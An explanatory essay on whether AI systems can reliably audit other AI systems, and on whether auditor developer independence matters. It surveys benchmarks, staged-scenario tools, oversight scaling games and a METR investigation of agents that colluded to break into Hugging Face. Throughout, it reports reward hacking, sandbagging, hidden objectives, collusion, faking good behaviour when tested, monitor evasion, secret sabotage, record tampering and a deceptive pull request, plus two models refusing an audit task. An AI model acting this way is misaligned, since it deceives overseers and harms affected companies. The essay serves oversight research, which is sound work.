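# Can one AI system reliably audit another, and does it help if a different developer built the auditor?

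## What does it mean for one AI system to audit another?

When one AI system (the auditor) audits another (the auditee), it examines the auditee's behaviour or inner workings and reports its findings to people. Both are usually large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text. The auditee often works as an agent, which means it takes a task, runs commands and edits files without supervision, and returns a result. The people who order the audit want to know whether the auditee did what they wanted, in a way they would accept.

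One AI system can check another at several points in the second system's life. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes overseers who audit a model before release, monitor it in use and investigate incidents afterwards. Some researchers use "audit" only for the check before release, but the question of whether to believe the AI system doing the checking arises at every stage.

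People delegate auditing to AI systems mainly because there is so much work to do. A single evaluation analysed in *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) had generated almost 13 million tokens (words or pieces of words). AI auditors are also fast, and *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that qualified people are hard to find.

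Most audits are motivated by concern about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers and overseers did not intend and would not accept. A related problem is reward hacking, in which a model games the score instead of doing the task. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes this as achieving a task "in letter but not in spirit". A model sandbags when it hides an ability by doing badly on purpose, for instance in a test of hacking skill whose result decides how tightly people will restrict it. Overseers also care about unintentional mistakes, which UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists alongside unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies.

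### Reading, staging and looking inside

In the simplest form of AI audit, the auditor reads a transcript of what an agent did and looks for signs of trouble. If the developer makes it available, the transcript includes the agent's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes while working out what to do. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI organisations, recommends monitoring this text because an intention to misbehave may show up in it. The paper also warns that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that the opportunity to monitor the text may be fragile. Even so, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls it typical for one frontier agent (one of the most capable) to monitor another's actions and reasoning text.

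Language models do much of this reading, acting as judges. The judge scores each transcript against written criteria, and people then look at the transcripts with the most worrying scores, so they may never see a bad transcript that scored well.

Reading shows an auditor only what the auditee happened to do. To learn what it would do in other circumstances, an auditor can question it or put it in a staged situation. Anthropic's tool Petri, released in October 2025, works this way. A researcher writes a short instruction in ordinary language, for example to test whether a model will resort to blackmail to preserve its goals. An auditor model plans a scenario and simulates everything in it except the auditee. It writes the imaginary user's messages, invents tools, and makes up the results when the auditee uses them. If a line of questioning reveals nothing useful, the auditor can return to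 an earlier point in the conversation and try another. A separate judge model scores the finished transcript from 0 to 1 on qualities such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In the pilot, Anthropic ran 111 of these instructions on 14 models.

An auditor often cannot uncover a model's hidden behaviour just by asking about it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduces 56 models with implanted behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, that they do not disclose when asked. An investigator agent has to find the behaviour using the auditing tools the researchers give it.

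A model that recognises a staged test may behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) illustrates this with King Lear, who divided his kingdom by asking his daughters how much they loved him, when they knew he was judging their answers. Anthropic explains that the third version of Petri has an add-on that runs tests with the standing instructions and surrounding software of a real deployment, so that the model has fewer clues that it is being tested.

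The remaining form of audit examines the auditee's internal activity. Between taking in words and producing them, a model works with long lists of numbers, its activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for turning these numbers into sentences:

1. The researchers make three copies of the model they want to understand. One copy stays frozen and supplies the activations.
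2. They modify a second copy so that it takes an activation and writes an explanation in plain language.
3. They modify the third copy so that it takes only the explanation and tries to rebuild the original activation.
4. They train the second and third copies together, and count an explanation as good if the rebuilt numbers come close to the originals.

Step 4 substitutes for a direct check, which is impossible because nobody knows independently what an activation means. The explanations can be wrong, and some mention details that are not in the transcript. But they can also reveal things the model never puts into words. In one test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the explanations showed signs 16% of the time that the model recognised it was being tested, although it never said so. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that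 newer models are better at solving problems without writing out the steps, which is a reason to expect more need for such methods.

Developers combine these approaches. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers of monitoring on the company's internal traffic. Activation probes (small detectors that read the model's internal numbers) come first, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, and finally a human response.

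The method in the numbered list makes it hard to keep the auditor separate from the auditee, because the part that reads the activations is a modified copy of the auditee. An outside organisation can build this reader for a closed model only if the developer grants access to the internals, and even then the reader has the same origins as the auditee.

### Four ways to miss the same offence

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to speed up a payroll program without breaking it. The program comes with 40 tests. After the agent's changes, one of them fails because the new code rounds some wages incorrectly. The agent rewrites that test so that it passes whatever the program does, runs all 40 again and reports that everything passes, even though some wages are still wrong. An auditor receives the 900-step transcript, which shows the agent editing the test at step 612, and reports no problems.

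Perhaps the auditor was not capable enough. It may have overlooked the edit among hundreds of routine ones, or seen the new line of code without realizing that the test could no longer fail. In that case, it would have missed the same edit in any system's transcript, regardless of who built that system.

The auditor may instead have read step 612, understood exactly what it did, and mistaken it for normal maintenance. In that case, both systems had learned from public code in which programmers disable tests they think are faulty, and both mistook this test for a faulty one. Neither meant any harm. This is shared error, a mistake that auditor and auditee both make because they have the same blind spot. Even a very capable auditor can make such mistakes, and they may not be apparent from its average performance.

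Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose the agent makes a bad edit in 5% of its jobs, and the auditor misses 10% of bad edits when researchers test it on a broad mixture from many sources. If the agent's bad edits resemble that mixture, 0.5% of jobs (5% × 10%), or one in 200, end with an undetected bad edit. If most of them come from a blind spot that the auditor shares, the auditor might miss 80% of them, and the figure rises to 4% of jobs, or one in 25, even though the 10% miss rate was accurate for the test mixture.

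A third possibility is that the auditor saw the edit, recognised it as a problem, and judged it leniently. Own-family favouritism is an auditor's tendency to judge or treat models of its own line or developer more favourably than others. In the payroll case, the auditor gives the transcript 0.3 for deception but would have given 0.7 to the same transcript from an unrelated model. The company's staff read only transcripts that score above 0.5, so they don't read this one. This can happen without any plan, because the auditor may score text more generously when it resembles its own.

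Finally, the auditor may have known that its overseers would want to hear about step 612 and deliberately left it out so that both systems could escape closer supervision. This would be collusion, in which the auditor and auditee act together against the people who ordered the audit. They can collude without communicating if each expects the other to cooperate, much as two shops on one street can keep prices high without discussing them.

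The company sees the same clean report in all four cases, so to tell them apart it would have to change something and run the audit again. A stronger auditor should catch what an incompetent one missed, and an auditor with different training might not have the shared blind spot. Disguising where the transcript came from, including its style, should remove favouritism. Collusion is harder to expose because a colluding auditor could also sandbag. It could fail on purpose in a way that looks like incompetence, or do well whenever it recognises a test of its own skill. An overseer therefore needs to know more about AI auditors than how often they catch bad behaviour in practice.

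Developer independence means that different organisations built the auditor and the auditee. It is a matter of degree, since two developers may still share data, methods or suppliers. Independence does not in itself make an auditor more competent, and it could make the audit worse if the other developer's model is weaker or lacks access to the auditee's internals.

There is no reason to expect a second developer to help equally with the other failures. Its effect on shared error depends on how much the two companies' training differed. If both models learned about testing from the same public code, using different companies may change little. Favouritism looks easier to remove, because an auditor from another developer is not judging a model from its own family, though it might treat a competitor's model too harshly. Collusion depends on the two systems' goals and on whether each can count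 on the other. Separate training may make shared goals less likely, but two systems with quite different goals could both gain from weak supervision. So evidence that a second developer reduces favouritism, for instance, would not show whether it reduces collusion.

### Independent people and independent models

In "independent audit", "independent" usually describes the people and not the model. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) argued for external auditors because staff inside a laboratory may go easy on a system to avoid being seen by colleagues as slowing things down. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines its subject as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. It calls for disclosure of financial relationships, terms that stop companies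 from shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was independent in this organisational sense. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research examined a hack of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face by OpenAI agents.

None of those safeguards determines which model reads the transcripts, and in practice an audit often has one kind of independence without the other. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents that developers use internally, and that developers often build those monitors from their own internal models. It proposes that independent evaluators work inside the developer and test its claims about the monitors,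 including the claim that the monitors are trusted. The evaluators would then come from outside, but the monitor would still be closely related to the agents it watches. Conversely, a developer's own safety team could use a competitor's model to monitor its agents, but the company would still decide what that model gets to see and what to tell the public afterwards.

Human auditors who work inside a developer can also lose their independence. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that embedding auditors among a developer's employees is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Replacing the auditing model would not fix this human counterpart of favouritism.

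In Petri's pilot, Anthropic used its own tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. A sceptic could ask whether Anthropic had an interest in the result, and whether the judge model favoured models from its own family. These questions are separate but easy to confuse. Anthropic later handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep the tool independent of any AI lab. That helps address the concern about the company but leaves the question about the judge open, because each new user of Petri still has to choose some developer's model as the judge.

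An outside organisation could instead train its own auditing model. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan by the nonprofit lab Transluce to train a model on a large body of experiments on a particular "subject model", so that it can answer questions about that model. Most outside auditors have no such tool, and confidentiality may make them more dependent on the developer. Where information is too sensitive to share directly, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors might work from AI-powered summaries or analyses of it. If the developer supplied the model that wrote the summary, a team with no financial ties to the company could still miss whatever that model left out.

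## How well do AI auditors detect misbehaviour, including in stronger systems?

To measure an auditor's accuracy, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. They can label transcripts by hand, or build a flaw into a model and see whether the auditor finds it. In these tests, AI auditors do well on misbehaviour that is plainly visible in a transcript. They do worse on deliberate underperformance, and worse still on hidden aims that the auditor has to draw out itself.

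### Transcripts with known answers

METR's *MALT* (2025) contains 10,919 transcripts of AI agents working on software and research problems. They cover 21 models and 403 tasks, mostly tasks that METR uses to evaluate new models. Staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts by hand. They judged 1,014 harmless and found behaviour in the other 1,676 that could spoil an evaluation.

Most of the reward hacking in MALT is natural, meaning that nobody asked for it. There are 103 such transcripts. In one, an agent told to speed up a model-training script skipped the training and passed off the original model as the trained one. Natural sandbagging was much harder to find, so METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform without getting caught. The agent often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, which would have made the auditor's job trivial, so METR had a second model edit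 out the mentions. For example, "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task".

METR then tested several language models as auditors. Each received a transcript in chunks, with the first few messages repeated for context, and gave a score from 0 to 10 with a reason. The best auditor for reward hacking scored a randomly chosen bad transcript higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 96% of the time. For sandbagging the figure was 91%.

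How many bad transcripts an overseer catches depends on the score at which people start reading, so those percentages alone don't determine it. A lower cut-off catches more misbehaviour, but people waste more time on harmless transcripts. METR estimated that its researchers could handle a false-positive rate of around 5% during an evaluation, or one harmless transcript in 20 wrongly flagged. At that rate, its best auditors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

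A year later, Hall and Thompson reran the test in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026), using GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano from the original study and three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two others, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused the task. At the same 5% false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

The newer auditors did better at detecting reward hacking, but their detection of sandbagging barely changed. A plausible reason is that sandbagging can leave less evidence. An agent that cheats on a coding task usually has to write the cheat into its code, while one that fails on purpose may leave only a wrong answer that a less able agent could have produced honestly. When METR hid the agents' written reasoning from the auditors, detection of sandbagging got worse but detection of reward hacking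 stayed about the same, though few of the reward-hacking transcripts had any reasoning to hide. METR thinks some sandbagging is impossible to detect from a single transcript and suggests comparing performance across many tasks. If that is right, a more capable auditor reading one transcript at a time won't help much with those cases.

The auditors' results barely changed when METR rewrote the agents' reasoning to be shorter, vaguer or in a mix of languages.

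The auditors also missed some blatant cases. One agent was supposed to speed up a program, but instead altered the clock that the scoring script read, so that the program seemed to run 1,000 times faster. A comment in its code described the trick. The auditor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave this transcript a score of 0 and explained that the agent had made valid improvements without tampering with any timers. In its evaluation of GPT-5, METR also found a few obvious reward hacks that its auditors had failed to flag. Lowering the cut-off wouldn't necessarily catch such cases, because the auditors rarely gave scores between the two extremes, and a transcript that scores 0 would still fall below the cut-off.

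Hall and Thompson likewise report trickier cases that their auditors missed and easy ones that all of them caught. In one of the easy cases, OpenAI's o3 edited the function that graded its work so that every submission would pass, and described the plan in its reasoning.

### What a 5% false-positive rate costs

Even a 5% false-positive rate can produce many false alarms, because most of what agents do is harmless. Suppose a company has 10,000 transcripts, of which 1% are bad, and an auditor that catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The auditor would flag 80 bad transcripts and 495 harmless ones.

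| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 flags, or about 14%, are correct. The company's staff have to read all 575 flagged transcripts to find them, and nobody reads the other 20 bad transcripts because they weren't flagged. If only one transcript in 1,000 were bad, fewer than 2% of flags would be correct.

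With the same error rates, the same auditor would have a far higher share of correct flags, about 96%, on the hand-reviewed part of MALT, because bad transcripts outnumber harmless ones there. A developer that judged an auditor by its share of correct flags on a test set like that would badly overestimate that share in deployment.

Cutting false positives makes an auditor's flags much more reliable if it doesn't miss more misbehaviour as a result. With a false positive rate of 0.5%, an auditor that still caught 80 of the 100 bad transcripts would be right in about 62% of its flags. Auditors usually have to miss more bad transcripts to reach a lower false positive rate, and METR sees much room for improvement where people can tolerate very few false alarms.

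Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested don't look feasible where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but look extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The arithmetic shows why the second job is easier. An overseer who knows the auditor's error rates can work backwards from the share of transcripts it flags, without finding out which flags are correct:

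share bad = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In the example, that is (5.75% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%), which gives the correct answer of 1%.

When misbehaviour is rare, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can make this estimate very inaccurate. If the true rate on the company's own transcripts is 6%, the auditor will flag 6.74% of them, and an overseer who assumes 5% will conclude that 2.3% are bad. If the true rate is 4%, the formula gives a negative number. Trends over time are more reliable, because a constant error mostly cancels out. With the original rates, a rise in the flagged share from 5.75% to 6.5% would mean that misbehaviour had doubled. This holds only while the auditor's error rates stay the same, and a new auditee that works differently could change them.

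### Finding flaws that researchers planted

In MALT the misbehaviour is already in the transcript, but an auditor examining a new model often has to provoke misbehaviour first, without knowing what to look for.

Anthropic set up a demanding version of this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Reward models are AI systems that grade a chatbot's answers during training, in place of people. The researchers wrote fake articles and papers claiming that reward models have 52 strange preferences, such as liking chocolate in any recipe, and trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on them. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these preferences. The model also exploited the other five, which is good evidence that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models. The researchers also trained it to conceal that aim.

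Four teams of human researchers investigated the model without knowing any of this, and three found the hidden aim. The fastest needed only one researcher for 90 minutes. All three had access to the training data and made their breakthrough by finding the fake documents. The fourth team, which could only question the model from outside, failed. One team's failure is limited evidence that access to the training data was decisive, especially as that team also lacked access to the model's internals. A real flaw might also have no such documents to find.

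*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to an AI investigator that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. Working alone, the investigator solved the puzzle 13% of the time. It often failed because it stuck to an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Searching the training data and inspecting the internal activity were both key to solving the puzzle. The researchers had used this puzzle while developing the investigator, so the rates may overstate its ability.

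Two other agents from the same project had narrower jobs. One wrote tests for a behaviour a researcher had specified, and in 88% of runs its tests could distinguish models with the behaviour from those without it. The other held many probing conversations and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to sift through the large number of suspicious transcripts it produced.

In AuditBench, a broader test, Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours by training a model on either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, either by having them imitate evasive answers or with a method that also penalised confessions. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

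With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which gives the audited model raw text without the usual conversation format and lets it continue, raised this to 58.0%. A model that has learned to hide information as an assistant may reveal it when completing a document. A helper model wrote many varied openings and gave the investigator all the results. When the investigator had to write its own openings, the tool made almost no difference, partly because the investigator never used it in two thirds of those runs.

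Tools that work on the model's internals helped less. They raised the average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but slightly lowered it on the models with the stronger secrecy training. One tool that altered activations to make the model more honest cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. The altered models confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false confessions.

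The auditee's training affected the success rate at least as much as the tools did. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker secrecy training, but in 22.2% on models that had learned from examples and had the stronger secrecy training. In the second group, no tool raised the success rate more than 2.1 percentage points above that of plain chat. Nobody knows which group a naturally misaligned model would resemble, so neither figure can be taken as the detection rate of a real audit. A more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 might also make better use of the same tools.

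None of AuditBench's 56 models is clean, so its success rates don't measure how often the investigator would wrongly flag a clean one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include clean models. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify those by questioning the models, examining their internals and training them further. It could not do so reliably, even with more access than most outside auditors get.

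Overt sabotage is easier to find. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. The researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. Petri, the tool that stages scenarios for the model being audited, generated about 2,100 transcripts. A human auditor used Petri's reports and transcripts to correctly identify all five models within two hours.

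On its own, the automated auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always recognised sabotage in individual transcripts, but lost the evidence when it combined them. For example, if 21 of 2,100 transcripts get the maximum score of 1 and the rest average 0.2, the average rises only from 0.200 to 0.208. The human auditor succeeded by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Bad luck also contributed, because all five models behaved more erratically than Anthropic's released models do. If the baseline had been a released model, the automated scores would have exposed all three saboteurs.

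*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to bring out hidden behaviour by retraining a small part of the model on a fixed set of examples. The auditor doesn't need to know what triggers the behaviour, which removes much of the searching. The method works in controlled settings, but nobody has yet compared it with other auditing methods.

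### Auditing a stronger model

Developers often want to audit their newest model, and the auditor may be older and weaker. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much this weakens oversight. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight. They used the results to give each model two ratings per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini.

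The ratings use the Elo system from chess. If the Guard has rating G and the Houdini has rating H, the Guard's chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). Equal ratings give 50%, and a Guard 400 points behind wins about one game in 11. The researchers plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better. They fitted lines to the data and used them to project how a Guard would do against a Houdini 400 points above it in general ability.

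| Game | The Guard's task | Projected success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debating models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly killing the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is worse than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would get 50%.

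These projections already assume that the overseers make the best use of intermediate models. A trusted weak model can check a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and so on. Each gap is smaller, but every step has to succeed. In one of the paper's illustrative settings, the Houdini is 500 points ahead in general ability and 300 points ahead in the game, and ratings in both roles rise point for point with general ability. A direct check succeeds 15% of the time. With two steps, each has a 43% chance of success, or 18% overall, and with three the overall chance is 16%. Chains help much more in games that favour the Guard to begin with.

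Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to an audit, but its 10.0% comes from extending fitted lines, and the Guards did better in the actual matches. Even the strongest Houdinis barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards. More capable Houdinis did better mainly because more of their malicious functions worked. Among the functions that worked, those from stronger models were no more likely to get past the Guard. However, the programs were short and the backdoors simple, while real attacks can spread across many files. The models are also well behind today's, and they were playing roles they had been assigned. Given these limitations, I would not rely on the exact percentages.

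The comparison between games is more reliable. Extra ability helped the Guards more than the Houdinis in Debate, Mafia and Wargames, but helped the Houdinis more in Backdoor Code. How much detection suffers with a weaker auditor therefore depends on the task, and a company that replaces a strong in-house auditor with a weaker one from another developer may miss much more misbehaviour in code review.

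A weak auditor also limits what people can learn by correcting its mistakes. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) considers a judge model that marks other models' answers. When a better model correctly answers a question the judge gets wrong, the judge marks that answer as a mistake. On yes-or-no questions, this can reverse a ranking. If every model tested correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right, and some that it gets wrong, the best model disagrees with the judge most often and ranks last.

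The usual remedy is to have people check a small random sample, work out how far the judge's verdicts are off on average, and adjust the overall result. This removes the bias, but the small sample still leaves uncertainty. How much the judge reduces that uncertainty depends on the correlation, ρ, between its verdicts and the truth. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, n human checks are worth at most n ÷ (1 − ρ²) human checks without it. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge no more accurate than the model it judges can at best double the value of the human checks, and so at most halve the number needed. In their experiments the gain was usually smaller, and exceeded a factor of two only when a leading model judged much weaker ones.

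For rare misbehaviour, the gain can be small. In the example with 10,000 transcripts, ρ² is only about 0.10, so 1,000 human checks plus unlimited AI verdicts are about as informative as 1,115 human checks alone. The company can learn more by using the auditor's verdicts to choose which transcripts to check. If it uses about a third of its checks on flagged transcripts and the rest on unflagged ones, 1,000 checks are as informative as nearly 2,500 random ones, according to the standard formula for this kind of sampling.

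### When the auditee recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can mislead an auditor. In the audit by Treutlein and colleagues, one saboteur model faced a staged scenario in which an employee claimed emergency authority and ordered it to release another AI system without permission. The model reasoned that if this was a test, refusing would build trust and might earn it more freedom for sabotage later. It checked the claimed authority, found that it didn't exist, and refused. Its actions were faultless, so only its written reasoning revealed its intent to sabotage.

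Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real opportunities, but recognises 60% of staged ones and behaves well in those. The auditor will then measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.8%. Running more of the same tests will make that estimate more precise, but no closer to 2%.

Evaluators often track test awareness by counting how often a model writes that it thinks it is being tested. A fall in that count is hard to interpret. Forkast, a news site, quotes Apollo Research's warning that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol might be less aware of tests, or its awareness might just be "less visible to evaluators". Forkast favours the second explanation because, at the same reasoning effort, the model thought about its grading criteria more often than its predecessor did. This evidence is only suggestive, since a model can think about how it will be graded without concluding that it is in a test. But a model's silence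 is weak evidence that it is unaware, because Anthropic's translations of Claude's activations suggested that Claude can recognise a test without mentioning it.

*GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model's system card (the safety report published with its release), describes a similar difficulty with a newer model. GPT-6 Astra behaves more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk scenarios, but it can also keep incriminating material out of its written reasoning and evade OpenAI's internal monitors in sabotage tasks. These abilities make it harder to confirm that the better behaviour is real, though it may well be. The problem matters most for sandbagging, because that is where the auditors in MALT relied on the written reasoning.

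Researchers can avoid the problem of evaluation awareness by studying ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports a review of 8,600 transcripts from a public collection of real coding sessions, where the agents had no test to recognise. But nobody knows in advance which transcripts contain misbehaviour, so someone has to check the auditor's flags by hand. When misbehaviour is rare, most of those flags may be false.

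### Flaws that arise by themselves

Tests on planted flaws could overstate or understate how well an auditor finds natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internal activity, so a flaw that emerged gradually from ordinary training might be harder to find. But their models were also trained to hide their behaviours, and a natural flaw might be easier to find in a model without that training. Researchers can also plant only the flaws they have thought of, so an auditor that finds all 14 behaviours in AuditBench could still miss one that nobody has imagined.

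Even MALT's natural examples have a bias of this sort. METR found its reward hacks by looking for anomalous scores, searching for words such as "cheat" and "exploit", and using some AI classification. The detection rates therefore apply to hacks conspicuous enough for these methods to find. METR also left 8,229 presumably harmless transcripts unreviewed and expects about 6% of them, or nearly 500, to be mislabelled. That is several times the number of known natural reward hacks, although many of the mislabelled transcripts may contain something milder.

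For these reasons, an auditor's failure to find planted flaws is more informative than its success. An auditor that misses a simple planted flaw will probably miss subtler versions of it, but finding the simple flaw does not establish that it would find the subtler ones.

A few cases of unplanted sabotage suggest how it can differ from planted misbehaviour. Anthropic describes simulated work in an AI laboratory in which models objected to the experiment they were supposed to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the key numbers in a training pipeline with zeros and let the run appear successful. It admitted this only when asked directly. The AuditBench models have learned to deny their behaviour when asked directly, so an investigator that had practised only on them might not try asking.

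## What happened when investigators relied on an AI auditor in a real incident?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. Some of the exercises had no valid solution by mistake. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents did so, and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR, they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, because they believed a scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag. But OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting flags they had already worked out.

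The people who investigated the attack had no known answers to compare an AI auditor's findings with, unlike the researchers behind MALT or AuditBench.

### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the message board with over 70,000 messages and files. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, three people reading 250 words a minute for 12 hours a day would need about five years to read them all.

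The investigators therefore delegated most of the analysis to agents running OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. They used roughly $400,000 worth of access to the model, which OpenAI provided for free. The model went through the full set of transcripts twelve times, each time looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. For each stretch of transcript, it listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, and wrote its conclusions. The analysis came to well over a thousand pages, so the investigators could not check all of it either. They read many messages and parts of many transcripts themselves, but an analysis agent had usually chosen those parts.

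GPT-5.6 Sol, the auditor, was also one of the models under investigation. It ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, and these did serious damage: one ran code on a Hugging Face production server, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. An unreleased OpenAI research model ran nearly all the other agents. OpenAI describes that model as similar in scale to Sol and trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Because OpenAI also built Sol, the audit had no developer independence.

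Some of the delegated work was easy to check. After the second visit, the investigators suspected that they had transcripts for only a minority of the agents' activity, and OpenAI gave them a much larger set. To test whether the larger set was nearly complete, an analysis agent took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. It found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more. A person can confirm such a match by comparing the two texts. Judging whether an agent meant to deceive someone can take many pages of context, and the investigators had much less opportunity to check the AI's verdicts on deception.

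### Errors that took time to notice

METR gives three reasons for caution about its own findings. The first is that its AI analysis agents made ordinary mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. When the investigators asked an agent to search all the transcripts for anything interesting, many of its claims did not hold up.

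The most serious known failure was that an early search for deception missed the agents' attempts to falsify their own records. The investigators discovered these attempts only on their third visit, and then ran a search specifically for tampering. That search also missed some cases, including tampering by the agent that had founded the message board.

The investigators think a reasonable person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They adjusted their instructions to the analysis agents and got somewhat better results, but they expect other errors remain. They caught mistakes that eventually contradicted something else they knew, so a wrong detail in an anecdote that nobody re-examined could easily have survived.

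Random errors affect some findings more than others. The search for agents that thought of warning a human found only three to six, none of which did so. If the search missed half of such agents, the true number would be six to twelve out of about 1,300, which is still very few. But a single missed case would make a finding that something never happened wrong. For example, the investigators found no agent that managed to erase earlier parts of its transcript, but they say they cannot rule it out.

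### Two kind accounts of a malicious pull request

The analysis agents also had biases, which more data would not average out. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

In the clearest example, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to open a pull request (a proposed code change that the owners can accept or reject) in a private Hugging Face repository. It described the change as temporary network diagnostics and asked people not to accept it. OpenAI describes what appears to be the same pull request and says the agents got Hugging Face's automated testing system to run their code, which sent out a network signal. So the attack did not depend on anyone accepting the change, and the dull description gave staff less reason to look at it.

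The analysis agent that wrote up this episode did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review it, and that agent suggested the first might have *overstated* the problem, because the attacking agent had approval from the message board and, as far as it knew, might also have had approval from the repository's owner.

These are poor excuses. The message board's users were other agents, many of them attacking Hugging Face, and none could give permission on the company's behalf. An agent with the owner's approval would hardly have needed stolen credentials and a false description. Asking the same model for a second opinion made the account less accurate, and someone who read only the two reviews might have concluded there was little to worry about. The investigators could correct the reviews because the evidence was short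 enough to read for themselves.

The investigators also could not assume the worst about every episode. In another transcript, an agent looked for a way of running code that would be "less suspicious". An analysis agent argued that the first agent was trying to get past an automated filter rather than a person. That may well be right, but the investigators could only tell by reading the surrounding text.

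METR worries that the summaries may be too charitable about the agents' reasoning and deception, and may also exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. One of METR's main conclusions is that the agents often tried to evade automated checks but rarely tried to evade human detection. This conclusion rests largely on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading, and an overly charitable reading would tend to support it even if it were false. It is much more certain that the attack happened and was serious, because the messages survive and Hugging Face investigated the break-in separately.

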